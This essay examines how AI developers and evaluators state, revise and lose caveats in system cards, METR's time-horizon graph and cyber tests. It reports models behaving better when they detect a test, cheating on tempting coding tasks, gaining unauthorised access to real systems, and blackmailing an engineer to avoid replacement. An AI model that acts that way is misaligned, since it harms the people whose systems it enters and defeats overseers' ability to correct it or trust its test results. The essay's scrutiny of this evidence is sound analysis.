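Developers sometimes add caveats after publishing a report. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026. Six days later, it expanded the alignment section to explain that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and should be considered alongside the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring. It also clarified which tests it had built after training the model, which matters because a model could do well on a test that resembles its training without behaving well elsewhere. People who read the card before the update, when interest was presumably highest, didn't see these additions.

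Anthropic revised its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publication. Most of the changes were minor, such as correcting the model's name on some figures, but the company also rewrote its description of one set of safeguards. Both companies list changes at the front of their cards, but readers who saved the first version won't see the list unless they return to the card.

The claims in a short summary can also be hard to interpret without the tests behind them. OpenAI's public overview, for example, describes Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which gives advice on designing, running and reporting tests, explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. It also warns that a safety claim is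 only as sound as the test behind it. One sentence next to each comparison would be enough to explain what "safer" means, and it would reach readers who never open the chapter on methods.

In November 2025, Google DeepMind published a short model card for Gemini 3 Pro and a separate report on the risks covered by its Frontier Safety Framework. Someone who read only the model card would have missed most of the detail about dangerous capabilities.

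### When a caveat changes the conclusion

Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards could run influence campaigns. The model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the campaigns had targeted simulated people and the test appeared to be saturated, meaning that scores are too high to distinguish one model from another.

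Those objections are fair, but they turned an alarming score into an inconclusive one, while the weaknesses of the biology tests left a reassuring conclusion in place, with a note that Anthropic was somewhat uncertain. Both sets of tests rely on stand-ins, a simulated voter in one and a harmless virus in the other. Readers can check for a double standard by asking whether the developer would have accepted the same objection to a result that suited it. Anthropic doesn't always resolve doubts in its own favour, though. For example, it treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people make known weapons even though it isn't certain of this.

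Anthropic raised its overall rating of alignment risk, the risk that a model causes a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. In July 2026 it described that risk as "very low" for Fable 5. By September it rated the risk as "low" and attributed the change to incidents during cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes four incidents. In three of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in an outside company's test setup left them connected to the internet. In the fourth, which the AI Security Institute reported, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test in which it had internet access. Anthropic blames poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It adds that it had described both of these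 model faults in earlier system cards.

Anthropic disclosed the faults while it still rated the risk as very low, and it changed the rating only after models had done something harmful outside a test. The change was reasonable, since a real break-in is stronger evidence than a simulated one. But a reader who fully understood both faults from the earlier cards could still have had little idea how much to raise their estimate of the risk.

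The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November, has a similar problem in biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by a blogger who reviews most major system cards, cites an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific problems. Graders gave none of the teams' reports more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also describes the model's errors of judgment as "subtle yet pervasive".

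Other results from the exercise were less reassuring. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 thought so in another. The teams also had operational problems that were not necessarily the model's fault. That caveat suggests that the exercise understated what the model can do, but doesn't indicate by how much.

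Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, but asks what higher score would have met it. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether the caveat about operational problems matters. If those problems lowered the best team's score by two points, its plan would otherwise have scored 5 for feasibility, and readers don't know whether a 5 would have changed Anthropic's conclusion.

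### Mythos 5.2 and the 43% figure

The same card contains one of the most specific caveats any developer has published about evaluation awareness. Anthropic's automated audit puts a model through many test scenarios and keeps a transcript of each. According to cheema, an investigator then examines each transcript with tools that show some of what happens inside the model, and an AI judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness.

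A score of 1 means the tools found no sign of awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean either that the evidence is weak or that the awareness isn't connected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means the tools connect the awareness to a particular choice or action. Anthropic reports the share of transcripts that score 6 or more.

| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
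| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Here it is useful to ask, as Batalis does, what a test measured and which claims that supports. If the scenarios and the judge were comparable for all four models, a reader can conclude that Mythos 5.2 acted more often than its predecessors on the belief that it was in a test.

The 43% figure doesn't measure how often the model recognised a test. The true share could be much higher, because recognition that had no visible effect scores 5 at most. cheema complains that the card's wording and incomplete results leave this unclear.

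The figure also doesn't show how the awareness changed the model's behavior. The 43% would include cases where a model would have deleted someone's files but held back because it suspected a test, which makes it look safer than it is. It would also include cases where a model misbehaved because it thought the scenario was a game, which makes it look more dangerous than it is.

Suppose, for illustration, that the audit finds bad behaviour in 2% of transcripts, all of them among the 57% in which test awareness had no visible effect. If the other 43% would have shown bad behaviour at the same rate without test awareness, the true rate is 2% divided by 0.57, or about 3.5%. But test awareness may be strongest in the scenarios most likely to elicit bad behaviour. If it prevented bad behaviour in all of the 43%, the true rate is 45%. If instead all the observed bad behaviour occurred because the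 model treated the scenario as a game, the true rate could be zero. The 43% figure is compatible with all three rates.

Readers need a comparison of the same model in the same situation, with and without signs of a test. In a small comparison of this kind by peralice, announcing a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's use of a shortcut from 34% of runs to 7%. The same announcement cut Fable 5.1's use only from 57% to 53%.

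Fable and Mythos are versions of the same model, so these results can be compared with Anthropic's. In Anthropic's audit, the share of transcripts with high awareness scores rose by 8 percentage points between versions 5.1 and 5.2. In peralice's task, the effect of announcing a test grew from 4 points to 27. This was only one task, which peralice chose as the most telling, and it differs from the scenarios in Anthropic's audit. Even so, the comparison illustrates that a modest rise in awareness can accompany a large change in the effect of awareness.

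In that experiment, the model behaved better when it was told of a test, so the test would make it look more honest than it is. On a wider set of tempting tasks, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. That comparison alone could overstate Fable 5.2's honesty. At least part of the improvement may come from recognising traps, because Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary coding task that happened to have exploitable flaws.

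A high awareness score doesn't necessarily make a model's test results untrustworthy. If the model behaved exactly the same way whether or not it expected to be watched, its results would be trustworthy even if it recognised every test. cheema calls this consistency evaluation invariance. Anthropic encourages it in the document that sets out how Claude should behave, but cheema found little or no estimate in the card of how far Mythos 5.2 achieves it.

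Anthropic kept its alignment risk rating for Mythos 5.2 at low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees. A careful reader could accept that rating and still give the audit less weight than the previous model's, but couldn't work out how much less from the published figures.

OpenAI's Astra card uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for a related problem, in which a model reasons in its written thoughts about how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI revised the name and substance of that section in the September 9 update. Counting what a model writes down will miss any recognition of being tested that it doesn't write down. Anthropic's method can catch some of this unwritten recognition, but it depends on an AI judge's reading of the model's internal workings. A model can also think about its grade without this affecting its behavior. So a lower figure from one company than from the other wouldn't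 show that its model is less aware of tests.

### What reviewers and reporting templates ask for

Mowshowitz's question about thresholds is an old complaint. In the 2025 post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman criticised Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI for usually not explaining how they got from test scores to conclusions about risk. He also thought they were drawing out too little of their models' abilities and publishing too little for outsiders to judge how much this mattered. More caveats wouldn't supply the missing explanation, because a reader can know every weakness of a test and still not see how its scores led to the company's conclusion.

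STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion, how they elicited the model's abilities, and what human baseline they used. For the Mythos 5.2 exercise, a developer following it might have written before the test that a feasibility score of 6 would count as crossing the threshold. Readers could then have interpreted the operational problems more easily by comparing how much they likely lowered the score with the gap between 3 and 6.

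In *Audit Cards* (2025), Leon Staufer and colleagues found that most of the evaluation reports they examined left out important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. They propose that every report cover six subjects: who the auditors are, the scope of the evaluation, its methods, the auditors' resources and access, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the results.

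The outside testers quoted in Anthropic's cards now supply some of this information. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, opens its summary on Mythos 5.2 by explaining that it was not paid for the work, that it wrote the first draft, and that Anthropic could then review and edit the text. METR approved the final version. Working unpaid removes one conflict of interest, but readers can't tell what Anthropic changed.

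*Evaluation Cards*, the 2026 tool that turns missing information into plain statements, would make omissions easier to notice. For the 43% figure, such a statement might read, "The developer has not reported how much this changed the model's behaviour." This could help because, as the experiments on silence suggest, readers tend to be too trusting when nobody tells them that something is missing. But a template can also encourage perfunctory answers, such as a "limitations" entry that would be true of any test.

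Overall transparency scores are a poor guide to whether developers disclose the limits of their safety tests. In the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades AI developers on what they disclose, the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100. Part of that fall reflects harder questions and a different set of companies. The index also covers subjects such as training data and energy use, and a company could score well on those while explaining its safety tests badly.

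### What the law requires developers to admit

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that did all its own testing must therefore make that clear, but the Act doesn't specifically require developers to list the weaknesses of their tests.

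The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This could cover a summary that leaves out a serious flaw the company knows about. However, the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company could usually defend its judgment that a low score meant low risk on those grounds. The law therefore gives developers a stronger reason to get their figures right than to draw cautious conclusions from them. Developers may also remove material to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

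Developers who sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for accepting a model's risks. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to what Mowshowitz and STREAM call for, since a developer might have to explain, for instance, that its conclusion fails if the model recognises more than a certain share of tests as tests.

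The public may never see that explanation, because the code requires developers to publish summaries of these reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. European officials may therefore receive much more useful caveats than researchers and journalists, who have only the system card.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that bring it close to California's law and delay its start until January 1, 2027. The act is unlikely to change much about which weaknesses developers must disclose.

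### Did developers fix what they admitted?

According to moral licensing, disclosing a weakness would make developers feel free to leave it unfixed. If that happens, the same admissions should recur from one report to the next. METR's three summaries of Mythos models allow a rough check of this prediction.

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on what the model could do, but couldn't find one. METR wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks to find the limit through testing alone. Anthropic had given METR only a small amount of additional information.

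By September, METR (2026) was relying mainly on information from Anthropic to assess how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. This approach let METR work around the shortage of hard tasks, but made it more dependent on the company it was assessing.

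In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. Drawing on much more internal information, METR then published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic.

The Mythos 5.2 card, published on November 9, only partly reflected that improvement. Its observations dated from September 23, before METR had finished the fuller assessment. METR pointed readers to the newer work, but someone who read only the card would have seen the less informed view.

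| Weakness | What happened next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR lacked tasks hard enough to find the limits of Mythos 5 (June) | It relied mainly on Anthropic's information (September) | Avoided |
| METR had little inside information (June) | Anthropic gave it much deeper access (October) | Largely fixed |
| Anthropic could edit METR's section of the card (September) | The arrangement was the same (November) | Repeated |
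| Anthropic might be underestimating evaluation awareness (August) | It reported a higher share, but little about the effect (November) | Mostly repeated |

This mixed record doesn't fit a simple version of the licensing theory, in which a disclosed weakness never gets fixed. But it can't show whether disclosure made developers more or less likely to act. Anthropic had other reasons to give METR more access. The July incidents had raised doubts about the company's testing. In September it had also promised stronger outside assessment and signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. Anthropic might have expanded access even if METR had never mentioned how little information it had.

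When a developer reports the same limitation repeatedly, it is hard to tell why. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, may keep appearing in reports because disclosing it has reduced the pressure to solve it, or because nobody knows how to solve it. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, so a developer could work hard on the problem and still report worse results each time.

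The weaknesses in the table aren't a fair sample either. Companies may prefer to disclose problems that they already plan to fix, which would make disclosure look more effective than it is. Whoever reports a weakness may also be unable to fix it. METR, for example, could report that it lacked information but needed Anthropic to provide more.

Evaluators with access to a company's internal records could run a better test. They could list the weaknesses staff knew about when a card came out, published or not, and have specialists who hadn't seen the card rate how hard each would be to fix. If the published weaknesses were then fixed sooner than unpublished ones rated equally hard, that would suggest that disclosure helps. Even this comparison could mislead, because companies choose what to publish. A regulator could avoid that problem by randomly selecting which known weaknesses a company must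 disclose, provided that it excluded from the selection any that would endanger the public if they stayed hidden.

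## What happened to caveats after publication

Readers of a system card can find its caveats, but people who learn about a result second-hand see the caveats only if everyone who passed it on included them. One of the best-documented cases is a graph by METR.

### What the time-horizon graph measures

METR introduced the graph in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It plots each model's time horizon against its release date. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Most of the tasks involve software.

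METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and times the ones who succeed. When it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. It then runs a model on every task several times and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a human time *t*, the model's predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the model's horizon, the task length at which that chance is one half, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6, the model reaches 80% only on tasks about a tenth as long as its horizon.

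The paper reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In December 2025, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to the graph, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper bound is about 11 times the lower. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly resampling its tasks, few of which were long.

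### How people misread it

In January 2026, Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, listed the common misreadings in a note for METR.

| Misreading | Kwa's correction |
|---|---|
| The model can work alone for about five hours | The tasks take a human that long, and the model is usually much faster |
| The estimate is precise | Kwa has "no idea" whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours |
| The horizon applies to all kinds of work | It is 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight |
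| People can hand over any task shorter than the horizon | Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more |
| Doubling the horizon doubles automation | The remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix |

Kwa didn't expect such corrections to reach many readers. In *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* (MIT Technology Review, February 2026), he told Grace Huckins that hype would "strip out all the caveats" whatever METR did. The journalist Derek Thompson reports that Kwa's colleague Sydney Von Arx told Huckins that "people are reading too much into the graph".

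Later that month, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. A model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as good, even at software. The story had explained two paragraphs earlier that the graph covers software development, so readers who started at the top saw that caveat. In April, The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) described optimists using the graph as proof that human-level AI was close, safety campaigners using it as evidence of coming disaster, and chief executives who had changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. The article pointed out that the graph supports none of these conclusions.

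Even digests of Huckins's correction describe the graph wrongly. AInauten's *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* (2026) calls it a bar chart of how many hacking and self-replication tasks a model can solve. *MIT Review Explains AI's Most Misunderstood Graph* (2026) confuses it with the benchmark charts that companies publish when they release a model. Both digests repeat her warning that people misread the graph, but neither explains what it shows. Thompson also wrote a list of myths about the graph, but only paying subscribers can read the full analysis.

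### Whether the headline figure should have changed

Some critics object to the figure itself. A contributor to *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that a 50% success rate is very useful to a programmer who checks the output and disastrous for a company that sends the output straight to customers. By this argument, companies need a horizon at 95% reliability or higher. METR also publishes horizons at 80%, but it doesn't have the data to go much higher. Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, while METR has only about 230 tasks altogether.

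*How to game the METR plot* objects that METR had just 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models' time horizons fell in 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

In March 2026, METR published its own check of how much the estimates depend on its choices. The table shows how those choices affect the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the top-scoring model at the time.

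| Method | Horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's published method | 12 hours |
| Cap every task at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times (very uncertain) | About 8 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours |

All of these figures fall within METR's confidence interval for the model, 5.3 to 66 hours. But every alternative in the table is lower than the published figure, so a reader who adjusted for the caveats should probably have assumed a horizon under 12 hours. METR had also just corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

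Kwa defends the graph by arguing that the trend matters more than any one model's horizon. If every horizon on the graph were twice as long as it should be, the trend line would shift by only one doubling, or about seven months, and its slope would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports him. This reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

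The defence has limits. Kwa accepts that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Fithian (2026) also found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that equal steps on the graph don't represent equal progress. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

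Readers who extend the trend into the future need these caveats most. Kwa notes that one influential forecasting model puts the first fully automated programmer anywhere from 2028 to 2050, depending on a single assumption about how fast horizons will grow. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the extrapolations from a different index of model ability, so converting from that index may account for some of the gap.

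METR had warned about such a gap. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the test tasks are "much 'cleaner'" than real work and that models do worse on messy ones. But nothing in the warning suggested dividing the horizon by more than 30, and a reader who took it seriously might have divided by only two or ten.

### The blackmail test

Losing the graph's caveats mostly made AI look more capable, but in another case a lost caveat made a model look more malicious. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) described a test in which the model played an assistant at an invented company. Emails revealed that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of replacing it was having an affair. In one version, where the new system shared Opus 4's values, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs.

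Anthropic explained that it had designed the scenario to leave Opus 4 only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Given more options, the model strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. The BBC ran the story under the headline "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed" and included Anthropic's explanation further down, where people who saw only the headline would miss it. The headline suggests that telling the model about its removal is enough to cause blackmail, but Anthropic had also given it a secret to use as leverage and limited its options.

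But dismissing the result because the test was contrived would also be a mistake. In a follow-up the next month, *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic found that models from other companies also resorted to blackmail in a similar scenario. Opus 4 did so in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. These statements may not reflect what the model actually believed, but the figures give no reason to think it would behave better outside a test.

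### The hacking results for Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave access only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The company claimed "a leap" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws.

The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. The main test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

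The Institute said it couldn't tell from this test whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also warned against reading too much into the model's failure to finish a second simulation, of industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the office network before reaching the machinery. In a later test, the version that Anthropic gave to its partners completed that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

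Some later accounts dropped these limits. Airbus Protect (2026), a security company, wrote that the Institute had tested the model against "real-world cyber capabilities". *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the think tank CSIS, repeated as fact that the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Accounts also differed on how many flaws Anthropic had warned about. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported thousands, while Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported tens of thousands.

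Officials reacted quickly. Insurance Journal reports that several governments met banks to discuss the risk, and that by early May the White House was considering rules for releasing new models. The policy institute IAPS, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk. The officials may have understood the tests correctly, since a government can accept that nobody has tried the model on a well-defended network and still worry about networks with weaker defenses.

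By May, many security specialists thought the alarm was overblown. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had made an explainer video about the model within days of its announcement, wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question.

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that Mythos Preview's advantage was clearer in exploiting software flaws than in finding them. On about 15 benchmarks, which mostly test exploiting known flaws, the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend. Organisations using it reported a far larger number of serious flaws than before, but they had also received up to $100 million in credits to look for them, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of them. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview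 found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Many sceptics also lost a caveat when they argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Some of the results they relied on came from an early version of Mythos Preview, and others came from benchmarks so easy that both models scored near the maximum. Anyone who followed only the sceptics would have underestimated Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws, while the headlines alone would have made them too sure that it was a breakthrough at finding flaws. Epoch AI put its uncertainty range for the seven-month figure, 3 to 13 months, in an endnote, where anyone quoting the figure could easily miss it.

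### Caveats that changed a decision

A caveat in the system card with the blackmail test also led Anthropic to release Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. Anthropic hadn't established that the model could substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, but it couldn't rule this out, although it had been able to do so for every earlier model. The safeguards included tighter security against theft of the model and filters to block dangerous biological answers.

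The uncertainty led to more protection because Anthropic's existing policy required the company to show that a model was below the threshold, which an inconclusive test couldn't do. However, Anthropic had written both the caveat and the policy, so it didn't depend on anyone else to notice or understand either.

METR also acted on its own caveats. In January, Kwa had warned that METR lacked tasks long enough for future models. In May, when METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to the graph, it placed a notice beside the data: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Visitors to the page see this notice without opening the paper.

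METR then changed the test in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment, such as designing an evaluation. METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Newsroom America's headline kept the distinction between verifiable tasks and judgment, reporting that AI gains "lag on judgment", but its article misstated the original graph's doubling time as four months instead of seven.

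At least one forecaster kept the caveats when discussing METR's estimates. Cotra had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In early March, when METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) why she didn't take the number literally, and she gave the full interval. She still concluded that her forecast was much too conservative, which is reasonable, since a noisy measurement is still evidence. But Cotra works at METR, so she is not a typical reader.

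Outsiders widely repeated the caveat that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was redacted. The study opens by disclosing that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, which METR had kept the right to reveal. Newsroom America called the study "heavily redacted", and Naam used the redactions to argue that Anthropic should publish more. Outsiders reported the study's statistical uncertainty less consistently. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gave the range, but Newsroom America reported only "a factor of two".

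The redaction notice probably did better because it came first, required no statistics to understand and was itself newsworthy. A confidence interval has none of these advantages unless its author puts it in the headline sentence. The notice doesn't seem to have changed any decision yet, but the effects of a caveat on officials may be hard to detect, because a minister who reads "unreliable" and decides to wait for better data rarely makes the news.

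### Whether uncertain findings spread less

In these cases, caveats were lost in headlines, digests, restatements by other organisations and forecasts built on the result. The cases can't show how often this happens, because these results became famous partly through arguments over their meaning, and nobody has documented the caveats that every newspaper repeated correctly.

A larger study measured only whether people share a finding less when its wording is uncertain. In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) analysed about 2.2 million Twitter posts that some 888,000 users wrote about research. They used a language model to score how uncertain each post sounded. Among posts by the same user, those that were one standard deviation more uncertain received about 4% fewer shares. Users whose posts were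 one standard deviation more uncertain on average received about 10% fewer. People who state their doubts may therefore lose some of their audience as well as some trust.

Posts that sound uncertain may simply report weaker or duller findings, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They had ChatGPT write two versions of each of ten posts, one that sounded certain and one that sounded uncertain, and showed 292 people one version of each post. People were less willing to share the uncertain versions (by 0.22 standard deviations) and trusted them less (by 0.39).

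One original post in the experiment reported that a probiotic "may increase" protein absorption. The certain version exaggerated this, stating that a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that the probiotic "significantly enhances" absorption. The uncertain version hedged twice, stating that it "might potentially enhance" absorption. Because the experiment didn't compare a plain claim with the same claim plus a caveat, the result doesn't show how much a single honest caveat would reduce sharing.

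A 4% difference is also too small to explain why the caveats vanished so completely from some accounts of METR's graph and Mythos Preview. Those caveats mostly disappeared when someone rewrote the result in fewer words, and a count of shares can't detect that rewriting. The researchers would count a post that began "AI is getting twice as good" as a confident message that spread well, with no way of knowing that its source had been more careful.
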